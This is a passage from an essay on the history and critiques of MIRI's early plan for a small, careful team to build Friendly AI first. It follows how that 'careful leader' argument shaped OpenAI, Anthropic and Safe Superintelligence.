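Muehlhauser wanted the institute to recruit people who had the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist and were also trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0". The institute would therefore have to find gifted mathematicians, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

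Hardware has mattered much more than the plan assumed. Small groups can make important discoveries, and the paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, but turning that discovery into today's models took thousands of staff and billions of dollars' worth of chips. A dozen brilliant mathematicians without those chips could not have finished first, however good their theory was.

### The handicap of a careful project

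Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI project to require a proof that each change the AI made to itself would preserve its goals. The AI would have to be good at computer science before its makers let it rewrite its own code, while a less careful rival could start with a cruder system. He expected "a large added delay" and considered it a "significant handicap", even for a project with more hardware or smarter researchers.

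Suppose human programmers triple their AI's programming ability every year. A reckless team lets its AI rewrite itself once the AI's ability reaches 1, and a careful team waits until it reaches 10. At the same rate of progress, the careful team starts self-improvement about two years and one month later. It needs a head start of that length to keep up, and a longer one if each proof takes time. Yudkowsky thought the delay might be shorter if the team could show that a class of changes was harmless, because the AI could then make such changes before it understood computer science.

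In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky had already answered people who said a team that stopped to work on safety would lose to one that didn't. He wrote that losing deeply frightened them, but that making a mistake themselves, "followed by six billion thuds", was not really real to them. Being the best project available would not protect anyone from a fatal error. This is a good reason for the team to keep its precautions, but it doesn't help the team win. The plan could succeed only if the theory was ready long before anyone could build the machine, which explains why the institute was in a hurry to start on the theory.

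A commenter on the 2012 post doubted that even this would be enough. In the commenter's example, the theory is complete by 2050, but several governments can afford an unsafe AGI by 2090 and a Friendly one only by 2120, and at least one of them would probably refuse to wait thirty years. Muehlhauser expected that if MIRI or a successor finished first, it would not be "with a big lead time".

### Keeping secrets and sharing the result

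Muehlhauser thought the team needed secrecy because most of its work would be on AI designs, rather than theory about friendliness, and those designs would be more dangerous if less careful people used them. He worried that Google or a hedge fund might hire a member away and learn everything that person knew.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of the plan, wrote the 2012 post on the team's sanity and pointed out another way for secrets to leak. If most of the team decided that the project was too dangerous and gave up, those who disagreed might leave and use what they knew to start their own project. Something similar happened later at OpenAI. Several senior researchers left in 2020 and 2021 after disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to start another rival. Unlike the people in Dai's scenario, they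 left to be more careful, but each departure still added a competitor. People who consider their work the most important in the world may find it especially hard to stay in a team that they think is doing it wrong.

Outsiders also had to trust the winners. In a December 2008 post collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson distinguished a friendly product, an AI that cooperates with its makers, from a friendly project, which treats the losers well. He thought rival projects could protect themselves by sharing information or buying shares in one another, so that everybody gained from whichever project won. He expected ordinary human distrust to be the main obstacle.

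Yudkowsky told Hanson that he was mainly concerned with the product. To prevent the makers from favouring themselves, he had proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, in which the AI would do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. But in 2013 he said he had more or less set this aside as "too difficult to do right now". Without it, a small group would have to choose the AI's values for everyone or keep control of the AI itself. A rival government would have had little reason to prefer that to losing to any other competitor.

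### Would the team get it right?

Karnofsky published the best-known critique of the institute in May 2012. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI and developed a formal argument that the AGI's goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if the team switched the AGI on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed no test before that point.

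He suggested building tools instead. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. A very capable AI could work the same way, offering plans for people to inspect, and might help solve the problem of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool didn't make a safe design much easier to find, though he did not deny some difference in safety. A systems administrator described how his own tools turned into agents. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it was reliable, let it act without asking.

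The administrator's account fits what has happened since. Chatbots began as tools in roughly Karnofsky's sense, and companies soon let them run programs and browse the web because customers found that more useful. Karnofsky had considered the argument that people would choose agents to get ahead of other teams. He replied that a programmer greedy enough to ignore obvious dangers would also ignore a theory of friendliness, since using it would slow the project down. The remedy would then be security measures against reckless programmers, which a better theory cannot supply. His reply is a strong objection to publishing a theory for others to use, but it matters less if the institute used the theory itself.

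Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget that year. A group that had failed to protect its own money was unlikely to keep dangerous secrets safe. Muehlhauser accepted the complaints about the institute's past competence, and replied that three or four people now checked the accounts regularly. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he wasn't able to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either.

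Dai doubted the team's judgement more than its administration. A team that had spent years on a theory might overestimate it, refuse to abandon it because of the effort already invested, or become attached to its status as the group that would save the world. He also noticed that the institute seemed to plan for one philosopher, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai argued from the record of past philosophy that a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to many different philosophical problems. If it had to solve ten and had a 90 percent chance of being right about each, it would have about a 35 percent chance of being right about all of them.

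Readers suggested having separate teams check the work. One borrowed a method from publishing to estimate how many errors remained. If two proofreaders find 30 and 24 errors in a book, and 18 of these are the same, the book probably contains about 40 errors (30 × 24 ÷ 18), including four that both missed. But the method assumes that the proofreaders find errors independently. Two teams that had learned the subject from the same few people would probably miss many of the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

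Such checks would also slow the team down. Dai pointed out that every reasonable safeguard anyone had proposed would at least double the resources the project needed, and would put it further behind people who did not care about friendliness. Muehlhauser replied that he would still rather have an AI built with 120 points of safety effort than one built with 40. That preference makes sense if the two AIs are otherwise alike, but Dai's objection was that the AI with 120 points would be finished second.

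### Does a careful entrant speed up the race?

Dai had raised a more basic objection in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). Trying to build a Friendly AI could make an unfriendly one more likely, for four reasons:

- People are competitive, and an attempt to build AGI encourages others to try.
- Ideas and code will leak to less careful developers unless security is nearly perfect.
- The team may build an unfriendly AI by accident.
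- It is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one.

He suggested that researchers might keep to subjects that are of little use for building a dangerous AI, such as the foundations of ethics.

Whether entering the race helps depends on how much safer the careful team is, how likely it is to win, and how much it provokes its rivals. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of finishing first, and a rival's AI has a 5 percent chance of being safe. If the careful team's AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, entering raises the overall chance of a safe result from 5 percent to at least 8 percent, even if it cuts the rivals' chance of safety to zero. But if the careful team's AI has only a 10 percent chance of being safe, the most Karnofsky allowed, the benefit disappears if the rivals' chance falls from 5 percent to about 4.4 percent.

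In a 2008 passage that Dai quotes, Yudkowsky argued that not working on Friendly AI could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility". If AI proved much harder than making people smarter, he saw "no harm done" in having tried. Dai answered that building an unfriendly AI might be about as hard as making people smarter, and building a Friendly one much harder. In that case, trying to build Friendly AI would draw effort away from making people smarter, the better approach, and help unfriendly AI arrive first.

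The institute never built an advanced AI, but it drew other people into the field. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, one of their first investors, through the institute's conference in 2010. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, and somebody would probably have funded such companies eventually. Still, Dai's first point seems to have been right, and the institute encouraged others mainly by arguing that AGI was possible and enormously important.

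### Other plans of the time

Dai preferred to raise human intelligence first. Cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as able as von Neumann, who would be better placed to build a Friendly AI or to see that they shouldn't try. He expected smarter people to recognise the danger more easily and to be less tempted to save time by ignoring it. In the meantime, others would try to delay AI. One reader doubted there was enough time, since economic, political and psychological pressures would lead somebody to build an unfriendly AI within a few decades. Another noted that nobody could be sure the new geniuses would work on safety instead of speeding up AI.

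In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to a worldwide surveillance system and able to command large numbers of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing more dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, while people worked out what to do next. Its makers would design it not to increase its own intelligence quickly and to hand over power after a fixed period, perhaps 200 years. The plan is less demanding than building a superintelligence that is safe forever, but the builders would still have to win the race to install it. They would also have to make a machine more capable than themselves keep its goals and give up power on time, which is a large part of the original problem.

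In the same year, Goertzel and Joel Pitt made the case for open-source development, in which anybody can read and improve the code. They thought a large and varied community would be more likely than a small, secretive group to notice mistakes and teach an AI sound values. They wanted the first stages of self-improvement to be slow, with many people involved, and they favoured building advanced AI sooner rather than later. This was nearly the opposite of the institute's plan, although the institute had once helped pay for Goertzel's AGI research. Openness removes the need to trust a secretive team, but it also gives every improvement to careless developers, and nobody can take back code that thousands of people have copied.

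Others wanted governments to take charge. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to ignore politics. The institute had dismissed regulation in its guidelines, predicting that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had relied instead on the quality of the most advanced projects. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the institute's belief that almost nobody in AI took the danger seriously. If the best researchers would be careful anyway, there was little need for a special team to finish before them.

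### MIRI gives up on winning

From 2013 MIRI focused on mathematical research and workshops. It had long feared helping others to build AGI, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. In 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

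MIRI then switched from trying to win the race to trying to stop it. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and the treaty proposals followed. Yudkowsky also came to favour making people smarter during a halt, which is close to what Dai had recommended in 2011.

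The institute once expected regulation to fail and a gifted team to succeed. It now thinks an international ban is more likely to work than any team, including its own. Its opinion of how hard safety is has hardly changed, but it has lost confidence that anybody could solve the problem in time.

### The companies at the front

Meanwhile, much larger organisations had taken up the argument that careful people should build advanced AI first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affected society. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI before it did.

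Karnofsky had thought the institute's plan would probably increase the danger, but he later came to support a version of it. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, which he led, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, who had also visited MIRI in 2013, was already working at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front than to leave that place to others.

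The companies changed the method, however. Yudkowsky wanted the theory finished before anyone built the machine, whereas Dario Amodei's approach was to develop the two together. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that people can do it like other machine learning research. This answers part of Karnofsky's old objection, since a company can test its methods on every new model instead of relying entirely on an untried theory. It also gives the company a reason to build ever more capable models to study.

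According to the summary by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky had also argued in 2013 that researchers would do best to leave many of the hardest problems until later, when more advanced AI could help solve them. Yudkowsky replied that by then there might be no time left, and that an AI able to help that much might not be safe to use. Leading companies now plan to have AI do much of their safety research, so they are relying on Karnofsky's view.

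The closest successor to the original plan is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. The company announced that it would have a small team and a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would keep safety ahead of capability. Within three months it had about ten employees and $1 billion. It has the talent that Muehlhauser was looking for, but its founders evidently expected to need computing power as well.

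A careful company in the lead may influence its competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stricter precautions for stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. But the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that November, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence.

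The case for a careful leader has also led people to start one competing team after another. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to be first, Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI, and Sutskever then left OpenAI too. Each group could sincerely believe that the world would be safer if it won. In most versions of the 2013 model, adding teams makes a race more dangerous, even when no team is more reckless than the others.

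A team's good intentions may not last either. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive so that the mission would come before profit. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A small research group might have been easier to govern, but it could not have paid for the chips it needed.

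Yudkowsky's careful team was supposed to end the race by winning it, with a lead long enough to allow for its precautions. The companies have leads of weeks or a few months, far less than the delay he expected careful work to cause. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival might have offered a way out of the race, but it applies only if OpenAI judges the rival careful enough and close enough to success. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing.
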